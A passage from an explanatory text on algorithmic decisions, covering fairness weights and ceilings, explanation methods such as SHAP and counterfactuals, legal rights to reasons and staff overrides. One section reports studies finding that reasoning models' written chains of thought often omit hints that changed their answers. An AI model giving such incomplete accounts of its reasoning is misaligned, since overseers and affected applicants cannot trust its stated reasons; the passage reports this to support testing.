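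The jump occurs because all the inspections in A are worth the same, and so are all the replacements in B. If moving one is worthwhile, moving all of them is. Real restaurants differ, so suppose the 60 in A ranged from 3.1 to 9.0 expected violations, in steps of 0.1. A penalty of 1.05 would then move only the ten inspections with the fewest expected violations, reducing the expected total by 5.5 violations, and a penalty of 2.05 would move twenty. The number moved would rise gradually with the penalty, and these two penalties would select the same restaurants as ceilings of 50 and 40, respectively.

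A penalty that rises with the number of visits also avoids the jump. If the designers subtract $0.03n^2$ in the original case, the first inspection in A adds almost nothing to the penalty and the fiftieth adds about 3, so the algorithm stops at 50. This matches the official's concern better than a flat penalty, since she objected to excessive targeting and not to the first visit.

Weights and limits behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose a bad supplier raises the expected violations in A to 20 per restaurant. A ceiling of 50 still blocks the last ten visits, although the city now finds 17 fewer violations for each blocked visit instead of 3, and nobody will notice unless someone recalculates the shadow price. The rising penalty would allow all 60 visits. Now suppose the designers had kept the flat penalty of 2.9, and a routine update raises the forecast for B's cleaner restaurants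 from 3 to 3.2. The algorithm would stop sending inspectors to A altogether, whereas under the ceiling A would still get 50 visits. A weight suits a goal that should give way to a strong enough reason. A limit is safer when a breach would be serious, or when small changes in the forecasts could change many decisions at once.

Setting a limit involves choosing what to count. Sweeney borrowed a limit from American employment law, under which an employer may be responsible for discrimination if one group's rate is less than 80% of another's. On google.com, 8% of Instant Checkmate's advertisements for Black-identifying names were neutral, compared with 20% for white-identifying names, a ratio of 40% and far below the limit. If she had instead compared the advertisements that suggested an arrest, 80% for white-identifying names and 92% for Black-identifying names, the ratio would have been 87%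 and the same advertisements would have met the limit.

Setting limits for groups also requires knowing who belongs to each one. Restaurants have addresses, but an advertiser cannot see who is looking at the screen. In *Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes* (2020), Gelauff, Goel and colleagues ran real campaigns to recruit people for civic processes. They found that Facebook's inferences about its users' characteristics were too inaccurate to produce equitable results, while lists of registered voters, divided by known attributes, were much more accurate. They also designed algorithms for splitting a budget that assume a platform can keep spending proportional across groups, but found that existing platforms offered very little support for reaching a representative audience. Researchers are still working on the problem of unknown group membership, for example in *Into the Unknown: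 Accounting for Missing Demographic Data when Mitigating Ad Delivery Skew* (2026).

### Weakening the reward on what can be measured

Some goals don't show up in the data, so nobody can write a usable weight or limit for them. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied the equivalent problem with employees in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They showed that when a task that cannot be measured competes for an employee's attention with one that can, the employer should weaken the reward for the measurable task. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, may get less of the teaching that encourages curiosity, which no test records.

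A simplified version, which leaves out employees' dislike of uncertain pay, shows why. Let a unit of the measured task be worth $B_1$ to the employer and a unit of the unmeasured task $B_2$, and suppose each extra unit of the first displaces $k$ units of the second. The best bonus per measured unit is

$$b=B_1-kB_2$$

An employee keeps doing measured work until the effort of one more unit is equal in value to the bonus for it. That unit brings the employer $B_1$ but displaces unmeasured work worth $kB_2$. She gets no extra pay for unmeasured work and does it up to the point where a little more or less makes no difference to her, so losing a little of it leaves her no better or worse off. Another measured unit is therefore worth having only while the effort it takes her, valued in money, is below $B_1-kB_2$.

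Suppose the measured task is worth 10 and the unmeasured task is worth 8. If each unit of the measured task displaces half a unit of the other ($k = 0.5$), the best bonus is 6. If it displaces a whole unit, the best bonus is 2, and if the unmeasured task is then worth more than 10, the employer does best to pay a flat salary. When the tasks help each other, $k$ is negative and the best bonus is larger.

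All this assumes that the employee does some of the unmeasured work without a reward, whereas an algorithm does only what its objective rewards. Halving its reward for clicks does not shift it to other work, because the choices that maximise clicks also maximise half the number of clicks.

The closest equivalent is to limit how far the algorithm can move decisions away from a practice that served the unmeasured goals tolerably well. A city could let the algorithm choose 50 of its 100 inspections and draw the other 50 at random from the remaining restaurants. In the original case, if the algorithm breaks ties at random, district A could expect 40 visits and the city could expect to find 500 violations. This is an inefficient way to protect A, because it gives up 5 violations for each inspection kept out of the district, whereas a ceiling of 40 visits would give up only 3. But it gives every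 restaurant some chance of a visit, which slightly protects goals nobody has thought of. Limiting the algorithm this way makes most sense when designers suspect they have missed something but can't say what, and little sense if the old practice was itself the problem.

With the arrest advertisements, Google could have given weight to a goal that is hard to measure by rotating the two texts equally. In the example of 1.1% and 1% click rates, Google would have lost less than 5% of the clicks, and the algorithm could not have shown one text more often for some names than for others.

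Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dividing jobs so that easy-to-measure tasks go to one employee and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A strong bonus for the easy-to-measure tasks then takes no attention away from the others. A separate human review applies this idea to algorithms. The algorithm ranks restaurants by expected violations, and an official whose own performance does not depend on the violation count checks how the list affects each neighbourhood.

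The reviewer needs to see totals by district, because no single visit looks excessive. If she strikes out ten visits in A, the city loses the same 30 violations as it would with a ceiling of 50, but she can choose the ten using facts the algorithm lacks, such as which owners have just refitted their kitchens. Her decisions may vary from week to week, though, and unless she records them nobody will know what weight she gives to the goal. (Inspectors who depart from a list for reasons of their own raise further problems.)

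### Finding out what people would give up

Few officials can say what weight they put on fairness. They may find it easier to choose between outcomes, which is what Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023) asked 1,532 Americans to do in a survey for *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*. Their case was GetCalFresh, an online service from the non-profit Code for America that helps Californians apply for food assistance. It advertises on Google to people who search for phrases such as "apply for food stamps", and its advertising budget in San Diego was roughly $400 a day. About 23% of adults living below the poverty line there mainly speak Spanish, but under Google's default allocation Spanish speakers submitted only around 7% of the applications that came from the advertisements.

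Koenecke and colleagues first measured how changing this would affect the number of applicants. They ran English and Spanish campaigns in alternating four-hour blocks so that the two wouldn't bid against each other. Spending the whole budget on the English campaign would bring in about 36 English-speaking and 3 Spanish-speaking applicants a day. Spending it all on the Spanish campaign would bring in about 7 English-speaking and 13 Spanish-speaking applicants. They assumed that dividing the budget would give results in proportion to the split.

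Switching the whole budget to Spanish advertisements therefore loses 29 English speakers and gains 10 Spanish speakers, a shadow price of 2.9 English speakers for each Spanish speaker gained. Koenecke and colleagues describe the trade-off here as six to one, which does not fit these figures. Spending 23% of the budget on Spanish advertisements would raise the Spanish-speaking share of applicants to only about 15%. Raising that share to 23% would take about 42% of the budget. The service would then get about 31 applicants a day instead of 39, but 7 of them would speak Spanish instead of 3.

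The price also depended on a setting in Google's software. With the software set to maximise completed applications, each one cost 3.8 times as much through the Spanish campaign as through the English one. With a target cost per application, the ratio was 1.4. The two settings were used in successive periods of about two weeks, so something else might have changed between them. Even so, it's worth looking for a cheaper way to serve a goal that is hard to measure before debating how much weight to give it.

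In the survey, each respondent compared six ways of dividing a budget, choosing between them in all 15 possible pairs. Depending on the stated price, 26% or 27% of Democrats and 46% or 48% of Republicans preferred the option that brought in the most applicants. The others were willing to lose some applicants to reach more Spanish speakers. Among Democrats, the option closest to the 23% share won most often. Republican preferences also peaked there, but less sharply.

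Respondents also chose between recruiting one Spanish-speaking applicant and three or six English-speaking ones. Most people in both parties chose the larger group. A designer who had asked only this question might have given Spanish speakers a weight of less than three. Because results change in proportion to how the budget is split, a weight below the shadow price puts all the money into English advertisements, just as a penalty of 2.9 left every inspection in A. Yet many of the same respondents chose a mixture when they saw whole budgets. Koenecke and colleagues point out that people who valued each applicant at a fixed rate would always have picked one of the extremes. Presumably respondents cared more about an additional Spanish speaker when there were 3 than when there were 13, which a question about a single swap cannot show.

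It is less clear how much respondents thought about the trade-off. Doubling it from three English speakers to six hardly changed how many chose the most efficient option. With only about 150 or 160 members of each party shown each trade-off, the survey could have missed a moderate effect. But Meier (2023), in *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs*, concludes that the public's judgments are generally intuitive and do not rest on complex calculations or explicit trade-offs. People may have recognised 23% as a fair share and moved towards it under almost any trade-off they saw. This would still be a real preference, but it would be a poor basis for calculating a weight to use in another city, where the trade-off might be much steeper.

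Feelings about the two groups may also have influenced some answers. In other versions of the survey, English speakers were the more expensive group to reach, and Republicans were still the most inclined to maximise their number. All the respondents were Democrats or Republicans recruited online. Koenecke and colleagues ran the survey in English and did not specifically seek out recipients of food assistance, who have the most to gain or lose. The researchers acknowledge these limitations and add that some respondents may have given the answers they thought researchers wanted.

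GetCalFresh later changed its budgets to bring in Spanish speakers roughly in line with their share of the poor population. This target share works like a limit and avoids the need for an exact weight. Officials in the restaurant case could do the same by picking a row from the table of ceilings. An official who picks 50 accepts a loss of 3 violations to avoid the fifty-first visit to A, but not to avoid the fiftieth. If that seems wrong to her, she should look at the other rows again.

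### The objection to numbers

Some people will object to the whole exercise because a number can distort the value it is supposed to protect, and they are partly right. The official was worried about a burden, but a ceiling limits only the number of visits, so inspectors could respect it while imposing heavier fines at each visit. The food-assistance survey also suggests that people do not have a single weight in mind. Respondents gave different answers to different questions, so whoever writes the question has some influence on the number.

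A more basic complaint is that some wrongs should not be traded against other goals at all. If Google had put a weight on wrongly suggesting that someone has an arrest record, the algorithm would still have done it whenever the extra clicks were valuable enough. A prohibition avoids this. Instant Checkmate's advertisements appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for the name, and Google could have banned the word "arrest" where there was no record. The ban would have lost some clicks, but Google could have enforced it without calculating their value, weighing them against people's reputations or making exceptions when the loss was large. It would not necessarily have removed the difference between the advertisements for Black-identifying and white-identifying names, which would need a separate rule.

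Refusing to choose a weight for a goal does not protect it, because the weight is then usually zero. The objective used to show the job advertisement had no term for balance between men and women, and who saw it depended on cost. An omitted goal can still be served if it happens to coincide with the stated one, or if somebody corrects the results, as doctors could for some of the patients whom the health-cost algorithm had ranked too low. Both depend partly on luck unless someone has planned for them.

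This is a strong reason to state the goal in some form, but it doesn't justify using whatever weight sounds reasonable. In the earlier recommender example, using half the correct weight recovered most of the value the site would otherwise have lost. In the restaurant example, a penalty of 3.1 leaves District A with no inspections and means that inspectors find 180 fewer violations, which is probably worse for its residents than no penalty at all. A designer can tell the two situations apart by running the algorithm with a dozen different weights and listing the resulting decisions. If inspections in A fall steadily as the penalty rises, a rough guess will do little harm. If they drop from 60 to 0 between one setting and the next, the city should use a ceiling.

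## Getting and judging an explanation of an output

Suppose a lender's algorithm estimates that an applicant has a 26% chance of defaulting, and the lender refuses her. Three people may want to know why. The algorithm's manager wants to know whether it has learned something wrong, so she needs to see how it treats applicants in general. The loan officer has to decide whether to rely on this score, and would benefit most from a sign that it is mistaken. The applicant wants to know whether the lender had her facts right and what she could change.

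An explanation that helps one person may not help another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) note that a regulator investigating one refused loan may need a different explanation from a data scientist debugging the model. According to a survey cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), organisations often use explanations only for internal troubleshooting and do not show them to users.

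### Reading the model itself

Some models are simple enough to read directly. In a points system, for instance, a lender adds 3 points for a missed payment and 2 for a recent move, and anyone can check the total. A generalised additive model is more flexible but still readable:

$$g(p)=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability, $g$ converts it to a scale on which effects can be added, and each $f_j$ is a curve learned from the data for one input. A manager can print and examine each curve separately. Because the model adds separate curves, the curve for income is the same whatever the applicant's debts are. Some versions add a few terms for pairs of inputs.

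Reading a model can reveal a pattern that is a poor guide to treatment. In a project that included the computer scientist Rich Caruana, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying, so that doctors could treat them as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that assigned a lower risk to patients with a history of asthma. The pattern in the data was real, but asthmatics did better because they received faster and more aggressive treatment, as Wang and colleagues point out and Caruana explains in an AAAS talk summary, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Their low scores were therefore no reason to send them home.

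The project's neural networks were more accurate than its rules, but the researchers considered the networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. The networks had learned from the same records, so they had probably picked up the asthma pattern too, and nobody could see what else they had learned.

*Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) lists chest pain, heart disease and an obstructed airway among the other conditions that a readable model associated with lower risk. It adds that jumps in a curve at round numbers almost always come from human habits or policies. An accuracy test would not expose these patterns, because learning them improves the model's score. Caruana considers the model good enough for a health insurer, which only needs to predict what will happen to patients under current care, but thinks it needs repair before doctors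 use it to choose treatments.

With an additive model, the repair can be as simple as redrawing one curve. Deleting the asthma column might not work, because the model could recover much of the same information from other inputs, such as the patient's medication. Reading a model also requires knowledge of the subject. A manager with no medical training might have accepted the asthma rule, or changed a surprising pattern that was correct.

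### Dividing a score among its inputs

When the model is too complicated to read, an analyst can use a second procedure to estimate which inputs mattered for a particular output. This is called feature attribution. One common method is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the black box on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that are most like the original. In symbols, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

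$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black box, $z$ an altered copy, $\pi_x(z)$ its closeness to the applicant's record $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ a penalty for complexity. If $g$ is a weighted sum, its weights are the explanation. They describe the black box only in the neighbourhood of this applicant.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed another method, SHAP, which gives each input a share of the prediction. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

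Suppose the lender's algorithm gives a typical applicant a 10% risk of default. The risk is 16% with low income but ordinary debt, 14% with high debt but ordinary income, and 26% with both low income and high debt. The refused applicant has both, so the explanation must account for the 16 percentage points above the typical risk. The separate effects, 6 points for income and 4 for debt, leave 6 points unexplained because low income raises the risk more when debt is also high. The Shapley method introduces the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one adds to the risk.

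| Order | Added by income | Added by debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 16 − 10 = 6 | 26 − 16 = 10 |
| Debt first | 26 − 14 = 12 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average | 9 | 7 |

Income is therefore credited with 9 points and debt with 7, which add up to 16. For any number of inputs, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

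where $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ a group of inputs already introduced, and $v(S)$ the prediction when the model has only those. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up contributions in this way, only one has three properties. The shares add up to the prediction's distance from the baseline, a missing input gets no share, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more.

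Twenty inputs form more than a million groups to evaluate, so analysts normally approximate the Shapley values. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes the general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, which combines LIME's weighted regression with Shapley values and assumes the inputs are independent. Another version, Tree SHAP, works with models built from decision trees, such as the winning entry in Boston's restaurant contest.

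The applicant could easily mistake her 9 points for the amount her risk would fall if she earned more. If the lender entered an ordinary income and left her debt unchanged, the algorithm would return 14%, a drop of 12 points. Even that figure would not show how a rise in pay would affect her chance of repaying, because the algorithm predicts default and does not estimate the effect of changing anything. Low income in the lender's records may partly indicate insecure work, and a second insecure job would raise her income without making her work more secure.

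### What would have changed the result

The applicant may learn more from a counterfactual explanation, which gives a small change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. Finding one means looking for the record $x'$ that is closest to hers and falls below the lender's limit $c$:

$$\min_{x'} d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\le c$$

If the lender accepts anyone with a risk of 15% or less, an ordinary income would have got her the loan by lowering her score to 14%, but ordinary debt would only have lowered it to 16%. The Shapley shares of 9 and 7 make the two reasons look similarly important, even though only income could have changed the outcome by itself. At a limit of 17%, either change would have been enough, and the lender would have to choose which to mention or mention both.

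Someone also has to define the distance $d$, which means deciding whether earning $5,000 more is a bigger change than owing $8,000 less. The answer differs from one applicant to another. The search should leave out changes nobody can make, such as becoming younger. A counterfactual describes the algorithm as it was on the day of the decision, and the lender may retrain it while an applicant spends a year paying off debt. A lender that wants people to act on a counterfactual should therefore say how long it will honour it.

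### When methods disagree

Two reasonable methods can give different main reasons for the same output. Suppose two credit files both record an applicant's late payments. Either file alone raises her risk score by 10 points, and adding the second has no further effect. A recent change of address adds 3 points. One method removes each input in turn and measures how far the score falls. Removing either file changes nothing, because the other still shows the late payments, so this method gives both files zero and makes the change of address the main reason. Shapley values split the 10 points evenly between the files and give 3 to the address. An applicant who received the first explanation would not learn that her late payments had counted against her.

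LIME's results depend on how widely the altered copies vary. Suppose a score rises sharply with income up to $30,000 and is flat above that. For an applicant earning $40,000, copies with incomes within $5,000 of that figure show that income has no effect, while copies within $20,000 show that it does.

To use SHAP, an analyst must decide what "without this input" means. Suppose an algorithm uses income but ignores postcode, and an applicant has a low income and lives in a poor district. Her predicted risk is 16%, the average for her district is 14% and the overall average is 10%. If the analyst fills in the missing income with values from all applicants, SHAP attributes 6 percentage points to income and none to postcode. If the analyst uses values from the applicant's district, to preserve the link between income and postcode, SHAP attributes 4 points to income and 2 to postcode, although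 the algorithm does not use postcode. The first answer describes what the formula uses, and the second describes what each fact reveals about the score. Lundberg and Lee's proof that the solution is unique does not settle which answer the lender wants.

A lender that tries several explanation methods could report whichever reason is least embarrassing, so it should choose the method, the baseline and the treatment of missing inputs before looking at any disputed case. If a dispute is about what the algorithm would have done with different facts, the simplest check is to run it again with those facts.

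### What happens when people see explanations

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether explanations help users notice when an algorithm is wrong. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some participants saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight inputs.

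People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's figure instead of adjusting it.

The researchers had also included apartments chosen to make the model err. Its formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The exception was an experiment in which participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the last experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the odd combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues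 think the formula gave people so much to look at that they didn't notice how unusual the apartment was.

The participants were laypeople using one simple model, so professionals might do better. But the researchers found the model's weakness by noticing how much value its formula gave to bathrooms, and they designed the test around it. Seeing the same formula did not help participants spot the weakness when judging an individual case. A loan officer may therefore benefit more from a warning that an application is unusual than from a list of weights.

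In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave 1,626 people an AI about as accurate as they were to help them judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence reached 89%. When the system also highlighted the words that most influenced its answer, they reached 88%. On every task, adding an explanation to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy, even when an expert had written the explanation. Explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more likely to accept it, and on beer reviews and logic questions they were less accurate when that answer was wrong.

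Earlier studies had found that explanations raised accuracy, and Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those studies was usually much better than the people. In one of them, people could detect deceptive hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't improve their judgement. If an AI is right with probability $a$ in a choice between two answers, and an explanation makes people follow it $\Delta$ more often whether it is right or wrong, accuracy changes by

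$$\Delta a-\Delta(1-a)=\Delta(2a-1)$$

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations reliably improved people's decisions when they were trying to detect deceptive text. This result is hard to interpret because people can become more accurate just by agreeing more often with an accurate AI. Agreeing 10 percentage points more often with an AI that is 87% accurate raises accuracy by 7.4 points, while doing the same with an AI that is right half the time doesn't raise it at all.

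More recent experiments report separately how often people follow correct and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy was 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. The researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time.

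*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had an AI's predictions and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who had only the predictions by just 0.09. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 is about one point. The gain over predictions alone was 0.28 in the studies most at risk of bias and 0.05, which was not statistically significant, in the most reliable ones. Attribution, counterfactual and example-based explanations did not differ significantly in their effect. The studies measured accuracy, so they don't show whether explanations help managers repair a model or applicants contest a refusal.

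### Evidence from doctors

Doctors know much more about their cases than most experimental subjects know about their tasks, so they might be better at spotting a bad reason. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when the AI also pointed to features that dermatologists use. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles they got right. With the explanations, 34 doctors improved and 20 got worse. But the doctors saw the same images both times, always with the explanations second, so seeing the images again may account for some of the gain.

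*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a map of the areas that had influenced it. The gain from adding the map was not significant.

The most encouraging result is from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those with no help, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw little more than a diagnosis.

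However, GPT-4's diagnoses also differed between formats. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it was no longer statistically significant when only cases with the same correctness in every format were compared. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out cases where help could have made the most difference. The experiment shows that the format of an AI's advice matters, but not how much of the benefit came from the doctors' ability to check the reasoning.

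A third group saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, a format meant to keep doctors from settling on one diagnosis too early. When the first diagnosis was wrong, doctors in this group adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 25% to 31% in the other two groups. An explanation that copies good professional practice can evidently still mislead professionals, so a hospital should test the exact format it plans to use. Few seem to do this. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies and found two that showed explanations to health workers and none that checked whether the explanations affected their decisions.

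### Readable models or tested ones

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that designers should build readable models from the start rather than explain black boxes afterwards, which is likely to perpetuate bad practice. She also proposes that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, nobody should use a black box unless they can prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* concludes that such a rule would leave very few black boxes in high-stakes use.

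Readable models are sometimes less accurate than complex ones, which is the usual objection to them, but the difference can be small or absent. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and the pneumonia project's neural networks were more accurate than its rules. But Caruana reports in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* that his additive models are often as accurate as fully complex ones. The dermatologists' AI was not a simple formula, but its designers had trained it to recognise the features doctors look for, with little loss of accuracy. On images from outside the original collection, its balanced accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 77.1% for a standard neural network.

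So accuracy needs checking case by case, and a lender can do this by building both kinds of model on its own data. Suppose the readable model is one percentage point less accurate, which means 100 more errors over 10,000 applications. If reading it reveals a fault that would have led to 300 wrong refusals, the readable model is the better choice, though the lender only learns this by building it. Rudin's rule requires proof that no good readable model exists, and failing to find one doesn't prove that. Requiring a serious, documented search would be more practical.

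Another reply is that people can trust a black box whose results they have tested. Rodu and Baiocchi (2020), in *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, think this is true if four conditions hold. The organisation must be able to compare predictions with what happens once the algorithm is in use, correct the algorithm quickly enough for the correction to matter, and tolerate the errors that build up in the meantime. The people responsible must also be willing to accept predictions that may conflict with their beliefs, including their moral ones. If any condition fails, someone has to examine how the model works before the organisation uses it.

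Film and product recommendations generally meet all four conditions. Predicting reoffending to decide whom to jail does not, because courts cannot see what jailed people would have done, wrongful imprisonment is a grave error, and defendants are owed a reason. Whether the conditions hold also depends on who is judging. An administrator may be content with software that sorts patients with mild symptoms if it works well on average, but each patient gets one prediction and cannot wait for the next version.

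The lender in the example would probably fail the first condition, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It might pass if it approved a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, which would cost money but provide the missing data. Applicants could still object to being judged on something like a friend's debts, even if that predicted default well.

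### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can explain their answers in prose, and many now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Loan officers may find these explanations easier to follow than Shapley values. But the written reasoning is itself an output, and it may leave out something that changed the answer.

Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers, then looked at cases where the hint led a model to change its answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so length didn't indicate completeness.

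The research group METR qualified this result later in 2025. When it gave models hints too complicated to use without working through them in writing, the models' reasoning nearly always showed that they were using the hints. Written reasoning thus seems to be a better record of long calculations than of influences that need no calculation. The influences a lender most needs to know about, such as an applicant's name or postcode, need no calculation. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both studies, so a lender would have to test its own.

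An organisation could test a system's written reasons for its decisions by running 100 applications twice, changing only the postcode. If 12 decisions change and none of the reasons mentions where the applicant lives, the reasons leave out something that affects the decisions. Running each application several times unchanged would show how many decisions vary by chance. This test is more informative than asking readers whether the reasons sound convincing. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists were about as likely to follow GPT-4's diagnosis when its explanation was wrong as when it was correct.

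### Reasons the law requires

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, an American lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific principal reasons, either with the refusal or on request. The lender cannot just tell her that she did not reach a qualifying score. It does not have to explain how or why each factor counted against her, and the official commentary on the regulation suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. In the example, "income" and "level of debt" might meet the requirement if they really were the main reasons. The lender would not have to tell her that an ordinary income would have been enough.

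In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a circular that lenders must give accurate reasons even when their algorithms are too complex to understand. The Bureau was interpreting the existing regulation, not creating a new duty, so lenders should not take a later change in its guidance as permission to stop giving reasons.

European law goes further in some cases. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case that the company responsible must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles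 it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National courts across the EU must follow this interpretation.

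Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Someone who is significantly affected by such a decision, and believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect in stages, so a lender has to check which rules already apply to its system.

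Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The Austrian customer could rely on data-protection law because the assessment was automated. If a loan officer refuses an applicant after considering the score alongside other evidence, data-protection law might not cover the decision. Article 86 could then entitle the applicant to an explanation of the part the score played.

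## Deciding who may override the algorithm

An override is a person's decision to depart from an algorithm's recommendation, as when a loan officer considers a score alongside other evidence and decides against it. Most organisations allow overrides because people may notice a goal the designers left out or a fact missing from the data. But people also make mistakes, so an organisation has to decide whose overrides to accept, and in which cases.

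### When an override reduces errors

Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Staff reverse 200 decisions, 30 of which were wrong. This corrects 30 errors and introduces 170, so the number of errors rises to 240. If all errors are equally serious, overrides help only when more than half of the decisions that staff reverse were wrong.

The staff in this example do know something, since only about 20 of 200 randomly chosen decisions would have been wrong. But to break even, they would have to find cases in which the algorithm is wrong five times as often as usual. This gets harder as the algorithm improves. If it erred in only 2% of cases, it would have to be wrong 25 times as often as usual in the cases they chose.

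Unequal costs move the threshold. Let $q$ be the share of reversed recommendations that were wrong, $L$ the cost of leaving a wrong one in place, and $M$ the cost of the mistake that staff make by reversing a right one. Overrides pay when $qL$ exceeds $(1-q)M$, or

$$q>\frac{M}{L+M}$$

Suppose an algorithm recommends which emergency patients should be tested for a heart attack, and missing a heart attack is nine times as bad as doing a needless test. For overrides to do more good than harm, doctors need to be right more than 10% of the time when they add a test and more than 90% of the time when they cancel one. If they add 200 tests and 30 of those patients are having a heart attack, they do 170 needless tests but catch 30 heart attacks, and missing those would have been as bad as doing 270 needless tests. If they cancel 200 tests and only 30 were needless, they avoid those 30 but miss 170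 heart attacks, which is as bad as doing 1,530 needless tests.

A well-designed algorithm would already take these costs into account and recommend a test for anyone whose risk was above 10%. Doctors can then improve on it only if they know something that moves a patient's risk across that threshold.

### What Boston's inspectors did with their lists

Restaurant inspectors can make only so many visits, so each override swaps one restaurant for another. If finding violations is the only aim, the swap helps when the restaurant the inspector chooses has more violations than the one skipped.

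Boston tested this in an early 2016 pilot that followed the city's prediction tournament. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) reports that two algorithms predicted violations substantially better than inspectors did, but inspectors often overrode them and the decisions did not improve.

A 2022 draft of *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, describes the design. In each of four two-week periods, inspectors ranked the restaurants in their ward in the order they intended to visit them. A simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. A more sophisticated one, a random forest from the tournament, also used Yelp data. The city took the top restaurants from each ranking, shuffled them into one list per inspector, and asked each inspector to work down theirs. Inspectors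 knew that the city had used data to add restaurants, but the city did not tell them that an algorithm had chosen those restaurants.

The draft compares restaurants that appeared in the top 20 of at least one ranking. It weights violations by severity, as in the tournament.

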